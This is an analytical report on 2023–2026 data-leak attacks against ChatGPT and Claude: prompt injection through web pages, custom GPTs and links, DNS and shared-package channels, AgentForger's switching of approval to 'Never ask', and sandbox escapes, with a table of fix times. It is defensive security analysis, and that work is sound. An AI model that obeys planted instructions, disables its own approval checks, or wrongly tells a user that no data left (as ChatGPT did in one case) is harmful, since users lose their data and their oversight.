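Four months after OpenAI published the rule, the company Permiso showed that text on a web page could still add images and links to ChatGPT's answers. Permiso planted instructions at the end of a software project's description on GitHub and used a menu command in the Firefox browser to send the page to ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the page accurately, then added a false security alert about a new device on the user's account, with a link to a site Permiso had chosen.

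In another version, the alert contained a QR code for the user to scan with a phone. The QR code image came from Permiso's Amazon storage. The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that Permiso hosted, so GitHub was not the cause. Permiso doesn't consider it a Firefox flaw either, because the browser only passes on the page's text.

Besides the user's IP address, browser type and the time, the image request could reveal to the server which page it came from. None of this is in the image's URL, so OpenAI's guarantee doesn't cover the leak. It doesn't cover the phishing either, since OpenAI explicitly excludes attempts to manipulate the user.

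It is less clear whether ChatGPhish broke the rule itself. ChatGPT should load an image automatically only if the crawler has recorded its address, and Permiso doesn't say whether the crawler had done so. The crawler may have found the addresses on the GitHub page, which was public. Firefox may also have put the page's text into the user's message, and the exception for user-supplied addresses would then have allowed them. If so, the exception is too broad, because it covers text the user neither wrote nor read. Neither company has confirmed this explanation.

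One of Permiso's images used a shortened link, which forwards the browser to a longer address. The link's owner may be able to change the destination later, and a match in the crawler's record shows only that the short address was public at some point. This hardly matters for data leaks, since the short address still contains no private data. It matters more for phishing, because the link could start leading to a harmful page after the crawler has visited.

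The QR code avoids the check more simply. OpenAI's software can examine the picture's address, but the user's phone opens a different address encoded in the picture. An employer's web filter on the desktop computer wouldn't detect that visit either.

Permiso mainly objects that ChatGPT presented the page's links and alerts as if they were its own, without showing where they came from. Labelling their source would address the phishing more directly than any stricter test of addresses, because a phishing site can have a public address. Blocking outside images in summaries would stop both the tracking and the QR code, and most summaries would lose little without pictures.

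### How Claude's rule differs

Before a fix in July 2026, Anthropic's rule for Claude's web-reading tool allowed only addresses that had appeared in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers, these included addresses in the output of the developer's own tools. Anthropic's software checked where in the conversation an address came from, while OpenAI's checks whether it was public before the conversation. Anthropic's rule was closer to the one Wu and colleagues inferred for url_safe in 2024.

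When the tool appeared in September 2025, Willison discussed the rule in one of his *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. He thought the ban on addresses Claude had composed itself would stop the most common leaks. But he warned that developers often paste outside text into what the software treats as the user's message, so an attacker's addresses could count as the user's. The same weakness may explain ChatGPhish. Anthropic now lets developers refuse addresses that appear only in the output of their own tools, which closes one of the routes Willison mentioned but not the one through the user's message.

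Ayush Paul found a gap in Claude's permission to follow links from pages it had already opened. He built a website for an imaginary coffee shop that told Claude to find the user's profile by going through an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. According to *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026), the site presented this as a way for AI assistants to identify themselves and showed the instructions only to visitors that announced themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would have seen nothing wrong.

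Each page offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each choice carried log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. *The Read-Only Lie* estimates that leaking the name, employer and home town took around 30 fetches, or about 143 bits. Claude had not been told the home town outright but had inferred it from the name of a school programming competition.

Each link led to an address one letter longer than the last, so Claude never opened the same address twice while spelling out a word. Neither of Rehberger's restrictions would have helped. Anthropic's tool kept copies of pages, but a copy is useful only when Claude reopens the same address. The tool also refused addresses longer than 250 characters, but a name fits well within that limit.

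OpenAI's rule would have made this design impractical. Paul's server could create each page when Claude requested it, but a crawler would have to record every page in advance. Covering all possible ten-character names would take 27¹⁰ pages, or more than 200 trillion. An attacker would instead have to reuse a small set of indexed pages, which caching and a ban on repeat visits could limit.

Anthropic's fix, which stops Claude from following links on pages it has opened, made the two rules more alike. Claude can now open only addresses that the user supplies or its search tool has returned. This is narrower than OpenAI's rule, because an attacker's pages must turn up in a search during the same conversation, while ChatGPT may open any address the crawler has ever recorded. It also restricts legitimate browsing more, since Claude can no longer go from a contents page to the chapter it needs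 unless a search finds that chapter. Anthropic warns in its guide that some risk remains, and advises developers worried about leaks to consider turning the tool off, limiting the number of fetches or allowing only known safe sites.

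## Which leaks went around the URL check?

OpenAI's public-URL rule applies when ChatGPT opens a web address or displays an image. In 2026, researchers described leaks that involved neither, so the rule did not apply. The data left through domain-name lookups, a software repository shared across different users' sessions, and the victim's own email account. Each route came with a useful feature, such as running code or sending messages.

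### Domain-name lookups

ChatGPT can write and run Python programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a container, a closed environment on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI blocks them from connecting to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the programs could not open web pages but could still look up domain names.

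Lookups use the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name such as `pictures.example` into the numerical address of a server. If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the address stored, the request passes through other servers until it reaches one responsible for that domain. Whoever runs that last server can see which names people look up. A program that looks up `maria.pictures.example` therefore sends Maria's name to the domain's owner, even if no such site exists and the program never connects to it.

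OpenAI already had reason to distrust made-up subdomains, which url_safe refused when Imperva tested it. The container's DNS service let them through.

Check Point Research gives no figures for speed, but it can be estimated from the format of domain names. A name can be up to 253 characters long. DNS doesn't distinguish between capital and lowercase letters, so an attacker has to encode ordinary text first. If 200 characters are free for data and the encoding turns every five characters of text into eight, one lookup carries 125 characters of text. A 2,000-character email would need 16 lookups, compared with about 2,000 requests if each address stood for one character.

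Once the victim pasted a malicious prompt into ChatGPT, every later message in the chat could leak. Check Point Research suggests that an attacker could advertise the prompt online as a productivity aid or a trick for unlocking paid features, which would give people a reason to accept odd-looking passages in it. An attacker could also put the instructions in a custom GPT, so that the victim only had to open it and start chatting. Both methods require more action from the victim than ShadowLeak did.

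Check Point Research demonstrated the second version with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and received an assessment. The attacker's server received the name and the assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not.

The model probably had no sign of a leak when it made the denial. According to Check Point Research, it assumed that the container could not send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer to an outsider. Safety training could not help because the model detected nothing to refuse, and the URL check had no URL to examine. The user saw no warning, although when a custom GPT contacts an outside service in the approved way, it must show the user what it will send and where.

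The doctor demonstration also shows why a channel that carries little data can do a lot of harm. The attacker didn't need the whole laboratory report, because ChatGPT had already reduced it to a short conclusion.

DNS replies can carry data too, and the researchers used them to send commands into OpenAI's container. That gave them a remote shell, which let them run commands in the container from a distance, but not on the user's computer. The commands did not pass through the model, so the model had no chance to refuse them, and the results never appeared in the chat.

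OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem on its own. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, about three weeks after it published the public-URL rule.

### A message board inside OpenAI's network

Programs often need packages, which are ready-made code written by other people and normally downloaded from the internet. OpenAI did not want to give the containers internet access, so it supplied packages through an internal service running JFrog Artifactory, a commercial product for storing them. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, containers belonging to different accounts could not contact one another, but they could all reach this service.

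The service also let a container attach text or other data to a stored item. In September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research reported in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* that this created a channel between accounts. A container from one account could attach data that a container from another could read moments later. The researchers split data that was too long for one attachment and reassembled it at the other end.

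An attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker uses their own ChatGPT account to leave a task in the notes.
2. The attacker gets an instruction to check the notes into the victim's chat.
3. The victim sends an ordinary message. ChatGPT answers it, but also collects the task and carries it out with the victim's permissions.
4. ChatGPT writes the result in the notes, and the attacker's session reads it.

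eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to manage the second step. The victim could paste a malicious prompt, use a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration, or open a shared conversation that already contained it and continue the chat. Shared conversations turned out to be risky in another way as well, since Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, describes an HTML preview flaw that needed nothing more than opening one.

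In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT read email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and sent it to the attacker's session while answering a single message. Even without connected apps, the attack could have exposed the conversation and any files in it. The victim saw a normal answer. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only clue was a label beside the reply, and ChatGPT recorded that label after it had read the mailbox.

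The attacker needed no server. The email data went from Gmail to OpenAI, then from the victim's container through the shared package service to the attacker's container, where the attacker could read it as an ordinary ChatGPT user. The separation between customers had failed, and blocking all internet traffic from the containers would not have stopped the leak, because the data never had to travel over the internet to get from one container to the other. The shared service existed because OpenAI had blocked the containers' internet access.

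OpenAI had already fixed a smaller failure of separation in May 2024. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how all the GPTs a person used once shared that person's container, so each GPT could read and overwrite files the user had given to another. Each user already had a separate container, so a malicious GPT could reach only the files of the person using it, whereas the package service connected different users' containers.

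OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had shut down the Artifactory installation involved. That removes this channel, but the containers may still need a source of packages, and any replacement would have to prevent one account from writing anything that another can read. According to medianet, Check Point also said that it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to a compromise of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that both cases originated in the same internal service. The article does not explain the service's role in the compromise.

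### Sending data out by email

In most of the earlier attacks, connectors only supplied the private data, but they can also send it out. In 2025 OpenAI limited custom connectors in Deep Research to searching and fetching documents. By 2026 ChatGPT could also write to some connected services. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* presents agents that a team can build once and share. These agents gather information, work across several tools and ask for approval when they need it. OpenAI's sales staff use one that drafts follow-up emails in their inboxes.

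An agent that can send email can include private data in a message. ChatGPT passes the message to the user's connected mail service without using an unfamiliar web address. One email can hold a whole document, so this channel can carry far more data than those that spell it out through page visits.

AgentForger, which the security company Zenity disclosed in July 2026, used this route. The victim had to click a malicious link, so it was not a zero-click attack. The victim also had to be logged in to ChatGPT, with access to workspace agents and at least one connected service, such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* shows the bait email, which offered a time-saving agent template. The link led to the real ChatGPT website, so checking the domain name would not have helped.

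Users normally build a workspace agent by describing what they want, then reviewing the settings, deciding which actions need approval, and testing the agent before publishing it. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* reports that a link could contain the first instruction to the agent builder, which carried it out as soon as the page opened. OpenAI had already restricted self-submitting prompts in ordinary chats after Tenable's report in 2025, but the agent builder was a newer page and evidently lacked that protection.

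After the click, the builder did the following without any further action by the victim:

- It created an agent from a template and attached services the victim had already connected. Since the victim had authorised them earlier, no new consent screen appeared.
- It changed the approval setting for Outlook. Actions that write or send something normally require the user's approval every time, but the attacker's instruction switched this to "Never ask".
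- It published the agent and set up several hourly schedules, five minutes apart.
- It ran the agent in preview mode, which is meant for testing but acted on the victim's real accounts.

From then on, the agent could check the victim's mailbox every five minutes for new tasks from the attacker. It carried out each task with the connected services and emailed back the results. Rehberger's planted memories and ZombieAgent had also let an attacker send new instructions, but they worked only when the victim used ChatGPT, while the forged agent ran on its schedule regardless.

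Zenity Labs classes the flaw as a cross-site request forgery, an old type of web attack in which a link or page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. A classic example is a link that changes the user's account password. In AgentForger, the unintended request created an agent that could keep making requests of its own. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) says the company demonstrated a dozen uses for such an agent, including collecting files and passwords, impersonating employees, and sending colleagues phishing messages that created more compromised agents. *Part 1* covers in detail only how an attacker creates the agent and keeps it running.

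OpenAI fixed the flaw within four days of Zenity Labs' report by removing the part of the link that carried the instruction. Zenity names a second cause, that the builder let a written instruction change security settings. The approval step was supposed to protect the user if the agent received bad instructions, but such an instruction could turn it off. Zenity does not report a change to this. If written instructions can still change those settings, an attacker who found another way to get text into the builder, perhaps through a document the user asked it to work from, might be able to do the same thing, though nobody has shown such an attack.

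### What could check a message instead of an address?

The public-URL rule has no equivalent for email, because almost every useful message is new and many contain private information that the user wants to send.

Asking the user to approve each message is the obvious substitute, and it is the default for workspace agents. eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting to people worried about the package-service attack, but the setting would have stopped that attack only if it covered reading mail as well as sending it. Approval also depends on the user's attention, and the low refusal rate among the developers in Anthropic's study suggests that this is unreliable. Requiring approval defeats much of the purpose of an agent that runs at night.

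At a minimum, the model should not be able to change the approval setting. If only a person clicking in a settings page could turn it off, AgentForger's instruction would have produced an agent that asked for approval before sending its first email. That would be an output-channel defence, like the address check.

A company could also restrict who may receive the agent's messages. If an agent could write only to colleagues, it could not have emailed its results directly to an attacker outside the company. But this restriction would stop OpenAI's sales agent from writing to customers, which is its job. Data could still leak if an attacker had already compromised a colleague's account, or if the agent could edit files and saved private data in a folder that an outsider can open.

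A message sent from an employee's work account goes through the company's own mail system, which can record it and may be able to stop it. Employers lacked this advantage with ShadowLeak. They could look for a forged agent by searching for a mailbox that keeps writing to the same unknown address. An attacker could tell the agent to delete its sent messages, but a separate log on the mail server might survive.

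Read-only connectors are safer, but Rehberger's experiment with Deep Research showed that they can leak data too. A user who adds a connector written by a stranger gives that stranger a way to receive data, however few functions the connector has.

### Images and link previews in other programs

Text from an OpenAI model may also pass through programs that don't use ChatGPT's URL check. OpenAI provides a log viewer where developers at companies that build applications on its models can review what the model wrote. The security company PromptArmor found that this viewer displayed images that an application had already blocked.

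Suppose a customer asks such an application to read a poisoned document, and the model writes an image address containing the customer's data. The application refuses to load the image, so nothing leaks yet. Later, a developer opens the log, perhaps because the reply looked odd. When the log viewer displays the image, the developer's browser sends the customer's data to the attacker. This is a client-side leak like the one in 2023, but it happens on the computer of someone who was not part of the conversation.

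PromptArmor also found that link previews in chat apps can leak data. When someone posts a link, the app often fetches the page to show its title and a picture. If planted text makes an AI agent in the chat post a link with private data in the address, the app's preview sends that data to the attacker before anyone clicks. OpenAI can apply the public-URL rule only to requests that its own software makes or controls. In another company's messaging app, that company or the person who installed the agent would have to turn off previews for the agent's messages or check each link before the agent posts it.

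## What does Lockdown Mode block, and how was it bypassed?

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts features that can send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February, about two weeks after the public-URL rule, and described it as protection for a small number of people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. At first only business, education and healthcare plans had it. In June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

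OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed. An attacker's text can still reach the model in an uploaded file or a stored web page, and the model may obey it. The setting is supposed to block the outgoing request that would send data to the attacker. In November 2026, Check Point Research published a way to send such a request despite the setting.

### What the setting turns off

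On its current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the company lists six restrictions. Three of them cover features that earlier attacks had used to send data out:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | Earlier attacks that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, so results may be old or missing | ZombieAgent |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web | The 2023 image leak, AgentFlayer |
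| Deep Research | Off | ShadowLeak |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user | Off | |
| Canvas | Users cannot allow its code to connect to the network | |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse | |

Users can still upload files and pictures for ChatGPT to work on, and can still generate images.

The rules for connectors depend on the account. On personal and self-managed business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and stops apps from writing to them when either would conflict with its protections. OpenAI doesn't specify which actions conflict, but it says ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents are unavailable.

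In a managed workspace, the administrator chooses which apps, and which actions within them, remain available to people in Lockdown Mode. Apps do not switch off automatically. OpenAI advises against allowing untrusted apps, or any write action whose result an attacker might see, such as saving a file in a folder that outsiders can open. It considers reading through a trusted app less dangerous, but notes that the app can still supply the data an attacker wants to steal. An administrator who let ChatGPT send email to anyone would leave open the route that AgentForger used.

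### Why stored pages are safer than public ones

Lockdown Mode's restriction on browsing is stricter than the public-URL rule, which still lets an attacker read a secret from the order in which ChatGPT visits public pages. If ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages instead, the attacker's server receives nothing, however many pages the attacker owns.

OpenAI calls this protection deterministic because no live request leaves its network while ChatGPT browses. The guarantee also depends on how pages get into the store, which OpenAI does not explain. If a request for a missing page caused a crawler to fetch it later, that visit could also leak data. A crawler that chose pages independently of users' requests would avoid this.

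### What stays on

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing. A planted memory could therefore still influence ChatGPT's answers, although it would have fewer ways to send data out. Lockdown Mode also does not affect Codex's network access, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk". Codex has a separate control that can limit the agent to approved domains.

In the six restrictions, OpenAI doesn't mention the containers in which ChatGPT runs programs, and it says ChatGPT can still work on uploaded files. The DNS leak that Check Point Research found came from one of those containers, and OpenAI was still deploying the fix when it announced Lockdown Mode. Nothing in the published restrictions suggests that Lockdown Mode would have stopped the leak.

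OpenAI says that data could still get out in Lockdown Mode through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques. It also warns that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong.

### What users give up

How much Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT depends heavily on the task. A lawyer can still upload a contract and ask about its termination clause with very little loss. A salesperson who connected Gmail so that ChatGPT could compare customers' messages with their companies' websites loses nearly all the benefit of the connection. Lockdown Mode also disables Deep Research, which is designed to read many live sources.

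When Lockdown Mode became available on personal accounts, Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good to me". It removes the ability to communicate externally, one of the three elements of his "lethal trifecta", without relying on the model to recognise an attack.

Most people will never turn on Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI says most don't need to. The company also acknowledges that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of some network features, and it wants users to decide for themselves whether to accept those risks. That position is defensible for a feature that restricts so much, but it works less well for people who don't know they have a decision to make. Someone who connected a mailbox in two clicks is unlikely to look through the security settings afterwards. The "Elevated Risk" labels may help, since they appear beside the risky features.

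Users of personal accounts can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. They could keep it on for private documents and turn it off to research a holiday, much as OpenAI advises developers to keep public web research separate from work on private data. The separation would be incomplete, because ChatGPT can bring memories from other conversations into a chat with Lockdown Mode off.

A person has to turn Lockdown Mode off from a menu, so planted text cannot do it the way AgentForger's instruction turned off the approval step. An attacker could still try to persuade the user, for instance by having ChatGPT say that it can't finish summarising a document until the user turns Lockdown Mode off. Many users would probably believe it.

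### A window outside the sandbox

Check Point's attack used a feature that ChatGPT gained in February 2026, the month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode. When a reply contains HTML, the code used to build web pages, ChatGPT can display it as a working page inside the chat. Duggan's *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (2026) explains how OpenAI tried to make this safe and where it left a gap.

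ChatGPT put the preview in a sandbox made of two frames, one inside the other. (A frame is an area of a web page that displays a different page.) The sandbox kept the preview's code away from ChatGPT's cookies and stored data. If the code tried to load something from the internet, ChatGPT asked the user for approval.

Code in the preview could bypass Lockdown Mode by opening a new window. ChatGPT had replaced the browser's command for opening windows with a version that asked the user first, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed new windows and exempted them from the sandbox's restrictions. The code could create another frame, which had its own copy of the original command, and use that copy to open a window without the user's approval. Lockdown Mode did not restrict what that window loaded.

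ChatGPT's replacement command was a poor safeguard because it ran in the same page as the attacker's code, which only had to find another copy of the original command. Sandbox permissions are a stronger control because the browser enforces them from outside, where code in the sandbox cannot change them. OpenAI's September fix removed both permissions from the outer frame, so the browser now refuses to open the window. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, OpenAI made the change on its own servers, and users had nothing to install.

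### Which apps leaked, and what they leaked

The attack was most dangerous in ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app built from web code with Electron, because the window opened there without a click. Check Point built a malicious custom GPT that sent the victim's conversation to an outside server while it was happening. The victim had to choose that GPT, but after that an ordinary conversation was enough to leak the chat.

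Browsers normally block unrequested pop-up windows. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a victim using a browser therefore had to click inside the preview before one could open. The attack could also start from a malicious prompt the victim pasted in, or from a shared chat.

Accounts differ slightly on what data could be stolen. Duggan writes that the GPT could send "the whole chat history", while Brinsa mentions chat messages. Duggan probably means the whole current conversation, since a custom GPT would not normally have a transcript of every other chat. The headline of a Korean news report, *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다* (송, 2026), also includes files.

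None of these reports describes Check Point taking data from a connector. On a personal account, Lockdown Mode would have blocked live access to Gmail or Google Drive, so the attacker would have been limited mainly to what the victim typed or uploaded. A managed workspace might have been more exposed. If an administrator had left an app enabled and ChatGPT had quoted an email from it, the email would have been part of the conversation. The window could presumably have sent it out with the rest, though nobody has reported testing this.

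The people affected had chosen a slower and less useful ChatGPT because they handled sensitive material, so even a leak limited to the conversation was serious for them. Duggan found no sign that anyone had used the attack against real victims. Check Point did not establish when the sandbox first had those permissions, so it is unclear how long the attack had been possible.

An attacker could also use the same window to deceive people, because it displayed ChatGPT's icon and the attacker chose its title and contents. Check Point used it to show a fake ChatGPT update that delivered malware. The desktop app required a click to download the file, but a browser downloaded it automatically once the victim had clicked in the preview. Check Point could also sign the user out of the desktop app and show a fake login page. These tricks don't send data out directly, but a stolen password could give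 the attacker access to every conversation in the account.

### How one shared link took over an account

Previews remained unsafe after the September fix. In October, Parameter Labs, whose attack needed only a shared conversation, escaped the same sandbox by another route. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two vulnerabilities were different but were in the same component.

Besides confining the preview to a frame, ChatGPT loaded it from a separate web address. Browsers prevent a page from reading pages on other sites, so code in the preview could not read the ChatGPT page around it. The two pages could still exchange messages through a standard browser feature, which is safe as long as the receiving page checks who sent each message.

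When a conversation contained an interactive graph, ChatGPT loaded a mathematics library that accepted messages from any site. The preview could send HTML to this library, which inserted it into the main ChatGPT page.

The page's content security policy, meant to be the last barrier, blocked scripts written directly into the page but allowed scripts from certain outside sites. Parameter found that one of these sites would repeat part of a request in the script it sent back, so an attacker could use the site to deliver their own code. AgentFlayer had exploited similar misplaced trust in a domain when it logged stolen keys on Azure.

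The code then ran as part of chatgpt.com, in the session of whoever had opened the link. Parameter confirmed that the code could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server. It could also make requests to OpenAI's servers as the victim. The most reliable version required the victim to click the Preview button. Another version opened the preview automatically and worked in all three of Parameter's repeat tests on a separate account.

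The victim had to open a malicious link, so this was not a zero-click attack in the sense used here. But the link led to the real ChatGPT site, and people often share ChatGPT conversations.

Lockdown Mode would probably have done little to stop this code, which acted with the permissions of the user's own browser session. The setting limits what ChatGPT's features can do, but it does not restrict conversation sharing. The code could take conversations from months earlier, including anything ChatGPT had quoted in them from a connected mailbox. In principle, it might also have prompted ChatGPT to search a connected account.

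### Why this was not a prompt injection

In Parameter's attack, the attacker prepared a conversation containing code, and the victim's browser ran it. This is cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker get code into a page the browser trusts, so that the browser runs it with that page's privileges. The victim's ChatGPT did not have to read or follow any instructions, so a model that never followed a stranger's instructions would not have protected the victim.

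Check Point's attack relied on the model a little more, because the custom GPT had to make the model produce the previews that leaked the chat. But a malicious custom GPT doesn't need a prompt injection, and the sandbox flaw was an ordinary browser error.

The distinction matters for the repair because developers know how to check a message's sender, strip code out of HTML and remove a permission from a frame. These fixes work every time, provided someone notices where they are needed.

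### Was the principle wrong, or the list?

Brinsa blames the bypass on OpenAI's list of restricted features. The announcement listed seven kinds of feature but not HTML previews, and OpenAI's help page doesn't list them either. Brinsa argues that a customer who accepts a more limited product for security is entitled to restrictions that apply everywhere the data can go.

That criticism is fair as far as the published list goes, but OpenAI had built a sandbox and an approval step for previews, so it had not simply forgotten them. It may have thought the restriction on Canvas code covered them. If so, the list was complete as written but one of the restrictions was faulty, though the result for the user was the same.

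Neither attack is evidence against blocking the routes by which data can leave. Check Point did not get data out through a feature that Lockdown Mode had successfully shut off, such as live browsing, and the technique stopped working once OpenAI closed the gap it used. The bypass does undermine the description of the whole setting as "deterministic". OpenAI can guarantee that Deep Research sends nothing out when it is off, but guaranteeing the same for the whole conversation would require finding every other route, because an attacker needs only one that OpenAI missed.

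Lockdown Mode lists the features to switch off, so anything new stays on until someone thinks to restrict it. Previews and Lockdown Mode arrived in the same month. An allow-list would be safer because any feature that can display a page, run code or contact a server would be unavailable in Lockdown Mode until OpenAI had reviewed it. Users would wait longer for new features, but people who have already given up Deep Research and live browsing would probably accept that.

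While Lockdown Mode is on, the desktop app could go further and refuse connections to any server outside a short approved list. OpenAI objects that such lists produce too many warnings, but that would hardly apply with live browsing already off. A company can impose a similar restriction with a firewall. The leak Check Point found was client-side, so a firewall that let ChatGPT Classic reach only OpenAI's servers would have blocked it without needing a rule for previews.

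## How quickly did OpenAI fix each reported leak?

OpenAI fixed one reported leak in four days and took about ten months to fix another. Its fastest fixes came in 2026 and were for ordinary web software bugs. Leaks that relied on planted instructions took at least six weeks to fix, and usually much longer. The evidence is thin, because only eight of the 15 leaks below have both a report date and a fix date, and only four of those have dates exact to the day.

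Most of the dates come from the researchers' own timelines. The dates for Rehberger's reports come from Embrace The Red's posts on SpAIware, the Azure attack and OpenAI's later mitigations.

| Leak | Reporter | Reported | Fixed | Days | What the fix closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image leak | Rehberger | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, on the website only | About 250 | One route, partly |
| SpAIware | Rehberger | June 2024 | September 2024 | About 90 | One route: images in the macOS app |
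| Azure bypass | Rehberger | Early October 2024 | About August 2025 | About 300 | Probably a class: data added to an address |
| Bing bypass | Tenable | 10 December 2024 | Unknown | At least 240 | Unknown |
| Memories planted through SearchGPT | Tenable | 30 December 2024 | Unknown | At least 76 | Unknown |
| Prompts in links | Tenable | 15 April 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 87 | One route: automatic submission from other sites |
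| AgentFlayer | Zenity Labs | Not published | About August 2025 | Unknown | Same as the Azure bypass |
| ShadowLeak | Radware | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 50 | A class: data added to an address |
| ZombieAgent | Radware | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 | A class: addresses neither public nor supplied by the user |
| DNS channel | Check Point Research | Not published | 20 February 2026 | Unknown | One route |
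| ChatGPhish | Permiso | 29 April 2026 | No fix recorded by 29 May | At least 30 | None recorded |
| AgentForger | Zenity | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 | One route: instructions in a link |
| Package-service channel | Check Point Research | Not published | Before 8 September 2026 | Unknown | One route |
| Lockdown Mode bypass | Check Point Research | Not published | 18 September 2026 | Unknown | One route: new windows |
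| Account takeover | Parameter Labs | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 8 | One route out of the preview |

OpenAI took at least 240 days to fix the Bing bypass, because Tenable demonstrated the leak on GPT-5, which OpenAI released 240 days after receiving the report. Zenity says OpenAI fixed AgentForger "within four days", and Townsend, writing for SecurityWeek, dates the fix to 8 June.

### When does the clock start and stop?

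OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, about 50 days after Radware reported it, but did not tell Radware. It acknowledged the flaw and marked it resolved on 3 September, 77 days after the report.

Radware reported ZombieAgent to Bugcrowd, which reproduced the attack and forwarded the report to OpenAI four days later, on 30 September. In late October Radware asked for an update, and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. The timeline has no further entries until the fix seven weeks later, so it is impossible to tell how much of that time OpenAI spent working on the fix and how long the report waited in a queue.

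Check Point Research did not publish the date it reported the DNS channel to OpenAI. Even with that date, we would not know how long users waited for a fix after OpenAI learned of the flaw, because OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself.

A fix date can also overstate what the fix achieved. OpenAI told Tenable on 30 April 2025 that its fix for prompts in links had reached all users, but Tenable found on 6 May that the attack still worked. While Rehberger was working on SpAIware, his planted text stopped working sometime in July 2024. He found another version that worked, and OpenAI fixed the image leak in September. The rule that stopped ShadowLeak had been in place for about seven weeks when Radware reported a way round it.

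The intervals look very different if all the leaks through automatically fetched addresses count as one problem. Rehberger reported that problem in April 2023, and 982 days later OpenAI released its fix for ZombieAgent, which limited such fetches to public or user-supplied addresses. After that fix, an attacker with enough public pages could still spell out short secrets.

### Did fixes become faster?

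OpenAI's fixes appear to have become faster over time. OpenAI took eight to ten months to fix the image leak and the Azure bypass, seven weeks to three months to fix the leaks reported in 2025, and four and eight days to fix two flaws reported in 2026. The main exception is SpAIware, which OpenAI fixed in about three months in 2024.

The faster fixes in 2025 may partly reflect when the leaks were reported. OpenAI closed the Azure bypass, AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak at around the same time, and a ban on adding data to URLs would have stopped all three. If OpenAI fixed them with one change, Radware waited seven weeks rather than Rehberger's ten months only because it reported its attack later. OpenAI has not said whether the fixes were connected.

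The two quick fixes in 2026 were for flaws in web software. ChatGPhish is the only leak through planted instructions with a known 2026 report date, and Permiso recorded no fix in the first 30 days. OpenAI marked Permiso's report as a duplicate, so it must have already known about the issue.

Recent figures also tend to look too good, because slow fixes take longer to become public. OpenAI's vulnerability reporting policy asks researchers to keep the details private while the company works on a fix, and many do. Parameter Labs reported its attack on 18 October 2026 and could publish ten days later. If OpenAI had needed ten months, as it did for the Azure bypass, the attack might have stayed secret until August 2027. Some slow cases from 2026 may therefore still be missing from the table.

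The best evidence that OpenAI began responding faster comes from two similar flaws. In both, a link to ChatGPT's website contained instructions that ran as soon as the victim opened the link. OpenAI took 87 days to deal with the flaw in ordinary chats in 2025, and four days to deal with the one in the agent builder in 2026.

But some leaks were harder to fix than others. In the agent builder, OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. In ordinary chats, starting a conversation from a link was a deliberate feature, which OpenAI tried to keep while blocking hostile uses. It tested a first fix on 1 per cent of users, gave it to everyone, learned that it had failed, and asked Tenable for ideas. AgentForger was also more alarming because it gave an attacker lasting access. OpenAI may have become quicker at fixing leaks, or the AgentForger fix may have been easier and more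 urgent.

### Are web flaws fixed faster than injection leaks?

A conventional web flaw is a mistake that developers already know how to correct, such as failing to check who sent a message. OpenAI fixed the two with known dates, AgentForger and Parameter's account takeover, in four and eight days. TechIntelPro's *Aurascape Aura Labs Resolves ChatGPT Agent Mode Vulnerability* (2025) describes a third, in which a security company found a way past safeguards in the workspace used by ChatGPT's agent mode. The company told OpenAI on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI released a patch by the middle of the month. This flaw is not in the table because it exposed no customer data.

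Two leaks through planted instructions have report dates in the same period, from August 2025 onwards. OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent, and ChatGPhish had no recorded fix after 30 days. All three web flaws were therefore fixed faster than either of these leaks. With five cases, the three web flaws would still come first one time in ten if the type of flaw made no difference. The pattern is suggestive but weak evidence, especially as researchers and companies chose which cases to publish.

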